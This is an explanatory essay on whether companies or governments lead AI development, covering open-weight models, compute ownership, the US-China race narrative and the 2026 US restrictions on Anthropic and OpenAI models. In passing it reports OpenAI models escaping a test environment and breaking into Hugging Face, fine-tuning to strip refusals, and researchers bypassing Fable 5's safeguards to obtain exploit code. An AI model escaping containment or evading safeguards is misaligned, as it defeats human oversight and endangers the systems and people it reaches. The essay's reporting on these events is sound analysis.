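# Do nations or companies lead AI development, and what did open-weight models such as Llama change?

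## What does it mean to lead in AI, and what is an open-weight model?

The best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems today are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest ones, and commentators often describe this as a race between the two nations. Governments themselves build very few. Industry now accounts for more than 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index.

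Starting in 2023, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published its Llama models for others to download, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba published strong models of their own. A company that publishes a model gives up much of its control over who uses it and for what, so the country where a model was developed may not be the one that benefits most from it.

### Training, weights and compute

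A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights together hold whatever the model has learned. Developers set the weights through training. They run huge amounts of text and other material through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make the error smaller. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word. Companies also measure and price model use in tokens.

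Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run an AI model. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Each request to the finished model also uses compute, though far less than training does.

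All this spending produces a surprisingly small file. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a model named gpt-oss-120b. Its 117 billion weights, when compressed, fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single high-end chip. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), a smaller version with 21 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Weights are very expensive to produce but very cheap to copy, and most of the argument about publishing them starts from that difference in cost.

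Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use, for instance on radiology images, and it takes much less compute than the original training. A derivative model is one made by altering another developer's published weights.

Developers can also borrow from another model through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so it works even on models that outsiders cannot download. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation helps developers catch up at low cost, but because it depends on a teacher, it does not by itself take them past the best existing model.

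### One request, two routes

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise its doctors' notes.

If the hospital chooses a closed model, the weights stay with the developer, and the hospital can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The hospital's software sends the notes over the internet to that company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. A filter may check the notes for forbidden content. The model then generates the summary token by token, a second filter may check it, and the company returns the text and charges for the tokens. The company can refuse the request, keep a record of it, raise the price, swap the model for a version that behaves differently, or close the hospital's account. A government with power over the company may be able to make it do any of these things, which is a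 concern if the hospital is in another country.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The hospital downloads the file once and runs the model on its own machine, so the notes never leave the building. *AI openness*, a blog post published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives healthcare and national security as fields where data can be too sensitive to hand to a third party. OpenAI's gpt-oss is available from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights, which keeps the computing bill down. OpenAI sees none of the hospital's traffic and earns nothing from it. According to OpenAI's help pages, the company does not serve these models through its own API or in ChatGPT.

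A hospital without a suitable chip can pay a hosting company to run the same weights. The host sees the notes and can cut the hospital off, just as the developer of a closed model can. But other hosts offer the same model, so the hospital can switch to one of them or buy the chip.

A developer cannot take back weights it has released. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their safety refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Being able to loosen a model's safety limits can also help defenders. After OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the clean-up required a capable model with its safety limits relaxed. According to an account that August by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the one that worked was GLM-5.2, an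 open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

This is why open weights often come up in discussions of sovereign AI, a country's ability to run AI that no foreign company or government can switch off. Open weights give the country a model, but it still needs chips and electricity, and it has no right to the next version, which the developer may keep closed.

### Why open weights are not open source

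Many people call downloadable models "open source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share the source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition for software, issued one for AI in 2024. The AI definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

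A typical open-weight release contains the weights and the code to run them, but little else. Dunivin (2026) points out in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* that researchers can archive such a model, test it independently, run it locally and adapt it, but warns against equating this with open science. Researchers cannot find out what data the developer trained the model on, and they cannot repeat the training.

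People disagree about how much training data a developer must reveal for a model to count as open source. Strict critics say all of it must be public, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that people who modify a trained model don't usually work from the original data. Very few prominent models meet even the Initiative's looser definition. When volunteers tested models against it, small research models such as OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral failed.

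In 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, proposed four labels in place of a yes-or-no test:

| G7 label | Weights and code to run them | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released | All released | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released | Released, or described in detail where sharing is impossible | Open source |
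| Open Weights AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Restricts some uses |

In everyday speech, "open-weight" covers both of the bottom two rows. Llama belongs in the last row because Meta's licence attaches conditions to its use. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the labels to 68 models that the firm considered relevant to the market. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 fell in each of the bottom two rows, and none qualified for the top two. RedMonk excluded OLMo and Pythia as uncompetitive, so the result covers only leading models. Fully open-source models were also rare in a wider count, making up 4 of 95 notable releases in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index.

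### Four kinds of lead

People who say that a country "leads in AI" usually mean that it has the most capable model. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given date. Claims about who leads may cover only public models, or also the models that companies use internally and outsiders never see. Among public models, the American lead is fairly clear. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by several months or more. Researchers use "lag" for a different gap, the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same score. The two gaps are easy to confuse at present because American companies keep most of their best models closed, while many of the strongest Chinese models are open.

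Another way to lead is to have the most widely used models, but use is hard to measure. Counts of users, tokens, downloads and derivative models may disagree. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on Hugging Face in both total downloads and derivatives, but download counts do not show whether or where people used the models. It is also hard to attribute use to one country. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that as more American companies run on Chinese open-weight models, part of what looks like American success in spreading AI rests on Chinese work.

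A model's revenue is only loosely related to how much it is used, because someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine pays the developer nothing. Chan judged American companies far more successful at earning direct revenue from their models, and linked this to their top models mostly being offered through paid subscriptions and APIs.

Leading can also mean having the power to decide what gets built, who may use it and whether the weights are released. No leaderboard tracks this power, and if companies hold it, a government can have little of it even when its country leads in capability, use and revenue.

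These measures can point to different leaders, even on the same platform in the same month. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one API, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The three American models in the top nine processed about 19 trillion. But an American model, Claude Opus 5.5, led in software implementation, the type of task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most. It took 22% of spending in that category, compared with 10.1% for the Chinese runner-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as 陈 (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* for the Chinese state site China.org.cn. Neither the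 token nor the spending figures cover the world market, since they exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic and models that people run on their own machines.

### Five things a government can do

A country includes its companies and people as well as its government. AI development is company-led to the extent that companies decide what to build, pay for it and control its release, and state-led to the extent that governments do. Companies and governments can divide these roles. For example, a government might pay for a model but leave every decision about it to the company, or pay nothing but forbid its release.

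The strongest thing a government can do is use the law to order a company to build a certain model, hand one over or stop work on one. Funding is a weaker form of control. State money for research, chips or young companies makes some projects possible, but the recipients may still choose what to do with it. Chan's testimony mentions a new $138 billion Chinese venture capital fund, for which robotics is a key target.

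Governments can also influence AI companies by buying from them, though how much depends on how much the companies need the money. The US Defense Department has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of the government's interest in military uses of AI. Paid in full, the four awards would total about a thousandth of the $650 billion that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026, by Chan's figures.

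A government restricts companies when it tells them what they may not do and leaves other decisions to them. Since October 2022 the US government has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits American chipmakers directly and Chinese AI developers indirectly. Voluntary requests can be harder to classify. In the summer of 2026 the White House called in the heads of the leading American AI companies to review a framework for vetting their most capable models before release. CEPA described the framework as voluntary, "for now". A company that complies with a voluntary request because it expects an order to follow is not deciding freely, but outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens.

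A government can also gain taxes, jobs, tools for its armed forces, and prestige from companies in its territory without directing them. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with those of the United States more broadly, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*. They did so even though DeepMind is based in London and had built AlphaGo to play a game.

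## Why do some people say that companies, not nations, are racing?

Most writers on AI treat a company's work as its country's, as did the Chinese researchers who linked AlphaGo to American strength. The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2023) objected to this habit in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The 2023 argument and its replies

The post grew out of an email to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit whose newsletter had described the United States and China as competing for advanced chips. The newsletter listed China's efforts to keep its access to them: smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was. Smugglers brought in some chips, companies in China bought those under the limit from Nvidia, an American company, and only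 the investment came from the Chinese government.

Sourbut concluded that "nations are not currently meaningful players in AI development and deployment", unless governments were hiding enormous projects. If there was a race, the racers were mainly American and British companies, with little or no oversight from governments or armed forces. Part of the argument was that chips were scarce, so one buyer's gain was usually another's loss, and this mattered most when the buyers sold to the same customers. Google stood to lose business if Microsoft got more chips, but it had less reason to care about Alibaba, which served a different market. On this reasoning, competition should be fiercest between companies in the same country.

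Sourbut held these views loosely and asked for corrections. One reader replied that the post understated what governments had done. American export controls could cripple Chinese AI development, China's subsidies to its chip companies might reach $150 billion, and any government can regulate the companies in its territory. Governments also did a lot to build the chip industry. The American military and space programme drove early demand for semiconductors, and Taiwan's government provided half the starting capital of TSMC, which now makes almost every leading AI chip.

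Sourbut accepted that governments had influence and narrowed the claim. He now wrote that they had had little or no say in "the course or nature of AI development" and had acted only through coarse, economy-wide measures, such as rules on chip sales. In the space race and the nuclear arms race, by contrast, governments had started and steered the work.

The narrower claim is harder to refute, but coarse measures can influence AI development more than Sourbut allowed. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and have concentrated on efficiency, wide adoption and robots. Chan, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, attributes this focus to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's priorities. Sourbut also wrote almost three years before the White House began arranging to vet models before release, which is a much more direct control on models than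 a rule about chips.

Another reader took up Sourbut's question of what people mean when they count Google or OpenAI as part of the United States. This reader thought most people mean that the companies provide taxes and jobs, follow American law and build American norms into their products, and that in a conflict the United States would have their technology and China would not. Most, the reader thought, don't expect Washington to take the companies over. This explains well why a government would care about a race it wasn't running, but it doesn't address Sourbut's point about who makes the decisions.

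### Rivalry inside each country

Kevin Xu, who writes a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, reached a similar view from the business side. In Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition*, published in late 2025, Xu gave up the word "race" because it implies a finish line that does not exist and a contest that only one side can win. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete with one another, as do Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose rivalry Xu thought might be even more intense.

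People in the US and China keep using each other's work. Researchers from both countries collaborated on 12% of the AI papers in one sample from 2022 to 2024. When the American start-up Deep Cogito announced the best open-weight model by a US company, others found that it was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

Xu also described a change that weakens Sourbut's economic argument. Because the American and Chinese markets are largely closed to each other's AI companies, those companies now compete for customers in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. OpenRouter also sells American and Chinese models to the same software developers. So companies from the two countries compete with each other much more directly than they did in 2023, although no government needs to run that competition.

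### Companies with powers like a state's

Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote in a 2021 essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that big technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which regulators cannot fully reach. His examples included the American companies Amazon, Apple and Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. He called the new order "technopolar", meaning that companies as well as states are its centres of power.

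Bremmer later illustrated this with an example from the war in Ukraine, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. By his account, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend the coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Musk refused, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer expected AI to produce more such situations, since only a few companies have the data, compute and staff to build advanced systems, and governments write rules too slowly to keep up.

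In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes what such power could look like in AI. Companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do. In a dispute over tax or content rules, they could cut a weaker state off from models or compute. They also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government might learn of a breakthrough or a dangerous flaw too late.

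"Sovereignty" is still a strong word for this. A state can tax a company, ban its products and jail its managers, and the company can do none of these things in return. Bremmer conceded in 2021 that the companies "face constraints on their power to act", as quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*. By 2025 he described how governments had fought back with export bans and industrial policy. He also thought some American technology leaders were now trying to capture the state rather than escape it, partly because they needed its support to expand AI.

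By then he had come to see the United States and China differently. In the United States, he saw company power and state power fusing. In China, he saw companies serving the goals of the Communist Party, and Segal agrees that the Party is in command there. If they are right, the view that companies lead the race fits only the United States.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, challenges the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to gain lasting dominance over the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

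One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on a joint paper and gives examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

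The companies then used the argument on nearly every issue where they had something to gain. In 2024 California was considering a bill to make developers safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

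Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI switch to wanting to "beat the Chinese" once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government support and makes calls for accountability look harmful to the nation.

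This is good evidence that companies had a motive and acted on it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the story is true, since a company can profit as easily from a true story as from a false one. Transformer accepts that some people who tell it are sincere.

The companies do not seem to have invented the idea of a race by themselves, either. In Transformer's own chronology, American fears began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the framing because they see AI as vital to national security. Critics in the same literature also point to the commercial interests of technology and defence companies. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker, Edelman, said that some people on both sides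 sincerely see a race and that both sides also use the idea to advance other aims. Edelman's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans constructed the idea almost entirely.

The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. The Biden administration restricted exports, which cost Nvidia sales. Because the industry was divided, it is hard to explain that policy as the government simply carrying out the industry's wishes.

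Transformer traces the Biden policy partly to a network of officials and think tanks, some of them funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Anyone who distrusts the race story because of who funded its promoters would therefore have the same reason to distrust some of its critics.

American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and the two governments want economic and military advantages over each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the further claim that both countries are racing to build superintelligence and that the first to succeed wins permanently. His case is strongest on this point. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the world does not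 yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

The same paper warns, however, that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. Transformer's account of a 2025 meeting in Shanghai offers a small sign of this. The meeting took place just as the Trump administration published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

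### Who pays, and who owns the chips

It is easier to show who builds AI models than to prove their motives. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI lists, companies built 87 alone and 5 with universities. Universities built only one alone. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. It would not include a secret government model.

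Computing power has also shifted toward companies. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019, when governments and universities ran many of the leading machines, to 80% in 2025. Government capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the biggest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Segal, using a different measure, puts China's share of the performance of the world's chip clusters at about 15% in May 2025. China's exact share is uncertain, but the American lead is very large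 by either measure. Chan told Congress that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI.

The companies that design the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world total. "Company-led" therefore covers both the companies that design models and the companies that own the chips, and a government that wanted leverage over OpenAI could put pressure on its cloud providers.

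Spending comparisons are less precise because governments and companies count different things. The investment figures below come from the 2026 AI Index, as reported by the business news site Quartz.

| Who spends | On what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | AI research outside defence, fiscal year 2025 | $3.3 billion | Segal |
| US Defense Department | AI budget request, 2024 | $1.8 billion | Transformer |
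| OpenAI | Compute, planned for 2026 | $50 billion | Epoch AI |
| Private investors in the United States | AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Quartz |
| Private investors in China | AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | Quartz |
| Chinese government funds | AI companies, total since 2000 | About $184 billion | Quartz |

OpenAI's planned spending on compute alone is about 15 times what the US government spent on civilian AI research. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Much of the companies' money buys chips and buildings to serve paying customers, which is more like building factories than doing research, and published government budgets may leave out secret defence work. But these accounting differences are far too small to explain the gap.

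In China, the government funds come to about $7 billion a year if spread evenly over 25 years, more than half of what private investors put in during 2025. Companies still build China's models, but the claim that private money pays for AI is much weaker there than in the United States.

### Could a government take over?

Who owns the chips matters less if a government can simply take them. Sourbut recognised in 2023 that much of the disagreement depended on how quickly, completely and coherently the American government or the Chinese Communist Party could capture the AI talent, models and compute in its territory. It also depended on whether either could then use them destructively against its enemies without harming itself, and when it would want to. If a takeover would be quick and complete, it makes sense to treat each company as a national asset in reserve. But a country's lead in AI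 is a poor measure of its government's capabilities if the takeover would be slow and botched, because the lead would mostly reflect where companies have their offices.

One reader of the post thought a government takeover was bound to come. The reader argued that if the Manhattan Project had never happened, and General Electric and a few other companies had kept tinkering with nuclear fission, they would eventually have been building bombs. The government would then have had to nationalise the work because it was too dangerous to leave alone. Rivals also copy winning moves, so one government's takeover would push the other to do the same.

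Sourbut thought this plausible but far from certain. Nobody could yet guarantee how a powerful AI system would behave, so it might harm the side that used it, more like a biological weapon than a nuclear one. That risk reduced the temptation to seize it. Progress in making AI obey its owner would lower the risk and could make a takeover more attractive.

States have more means to control technology than they once did. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that the printing press spread because no political structure of its time was strong enough to stop it, whereas modern states have rarely failed to lock down a technology. Leicht calls the Crypto Wars, the long fight over public access to strong encryption, the most obvious exception, and expects governments to act once the danger from AI is visible enough.

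Some of the three things a government would have to capture are easier to take than others. Compute sits in large buildings, and a handful of companies own most of it. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad too. Seized chips also lose their importance quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate a government that took every chip in its territory and bought no more would lose two-thirds of its share of the world total within a year. To keep its share, it would need new chips, nearly all of which come from TSMC's factories.

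Models are easier to seize than chips because the weights are a file, which a government could copy without interrupting the company's business. But if the developer has already published the weights, a takeover does not give the government exclusive control of the model.

People are probably the hardest to capture. Segal points out that the ability to build new models and the knowledge of how existing ones fail lie mainly in the leading companies. Their researchers can resign, work badly or emigrate. Washington might also struggle to replace them, since Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

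Simulation games offer some evidence about how a takeover might begin, although players risk nothing and real leaders might behave differently. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology companies in the games generally started out racing one another, much as Sourbut described. They then tended to form national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Cooperation usually needed leaders to push for it. Full nationalisation was easier in China, while partnerships between government and companies were easier in the United States.

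## How much control does the US government have over AI companies?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models without taking over the company. The Commerce Department sent a letter, and Anthropic began cutting off access to the models worldwide the same day. No other event so strongly supports the view that the US government leads AI development. The department took its method from its older controls on chip exports.

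### How chip export controls work

The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Sending a listed item to a restricted destination requires a licence, which the department can refuse. The rules also cover many foreign goods that depend on American technology, including the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

In October 2022 the department added advanced AI chips to the list, defining them by how fast they compute and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It computed nearly as fast as Nvidia's best chip but exchanged data more slowly, so it was legal to sell to them. A year later the department closed this loophole by setting limits based on computing performance, and Nvidia brought out a much weaker chip, the H20.

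The Biden administration took its broadest step in its last days, in January 2025, with the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. That May, the Trump administration promised a replacement and announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block considered possibilities ranging from stricter licensing worldwide to controls aimed only at smuggling hotspots.

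US policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling even its H20 chip to China without a licence. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied Trump, officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Enforcement also slowed. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had gone nine months without adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global (2026).

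So the government can stop an American company from selling its best product in China, the world's second-largest economy, which is a great deal of power. But these measures only forbid or tax sales. Officials did not tell Nvidia what to design, and the company helped loosen the rules.

The department can act faster than a public rule allows by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, officials have used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Until 2026 they had never used one to control access to an AI model.

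### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's first big clash with Anthropic came early in 2026, when the Defense Department wanted purchase terms that would let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In February the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the label in the federal courts.

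The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon held as a principle that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, decide how the armed forces use a tool. Anthropic's position was that selling a product did not oblige it to support every use the law had not yet forbidden.

The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could punish the company for refusing, and other companies were watching. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Because the government can choose among several suppliers, it doesn't need every one of them to accept its terms.

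### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. The main worry was hacking, because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people.

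Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to Bove.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, and this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

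The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

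In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant" amount of compute for government research.

The security case for the order is hard to judge because the government never published its evidence. When Anthropic repeated the tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including several older and weaker ones. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because most of those models were on sale to the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks itself. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before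 the order. If the report is right, Amazon helped prompt the government's strongest action against another technology company.

The legal case for the order looks weak. The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the department's position. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which would be unnecessary if the department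 already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Even doubtful authority was enough to put pressure on Anthropic, though. A lawsuit can easily take longer than 19 days, and Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will.

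### From a voluntary framework to a licence

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that promised a much gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and could choose those early partners together with officials.

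The technology industry had already influenced this plan. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, in front of company chief executives, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute. Trump and his advisers had doubts, and technology executives opposed it. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a leaked draft had given the government 90 days of early access.

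One clause of the order rules out reading that section as permission for "mandatory governmental licensing". The Commerce Department's letter did not strictly break this promise, because the department used a separate law and the order left agencies' existing powers unchanged. That distinction would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to volunteer.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it released it to about 20 partners instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer.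 OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording, saying that the company had shared the partners' names with the government and that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from government leaders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries (Fortune, 2026) and said the company had made many changes during the talks.

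In October, Adam Conner described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. He had already set out the argument at length in the Center for American Progress article. No single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress had not clearly given him that power. Companies volunteer because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The fear is that a president could use the power to play favourites, for example by secretly approving one party's access to a powerful new model before an election and refusing the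 other's.

People with quite different politics agree about the licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had set up involuntary pre-approval from the start. The best evidence comes from the government. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

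The present arrangement is an unusual kind of licence. An ordinary licensing law forbids an activity until an official approves it, publishes the standard and gives the applicant a way to appeal. Under the present arrangement, a company could still release a model without telling anyone and risk the consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

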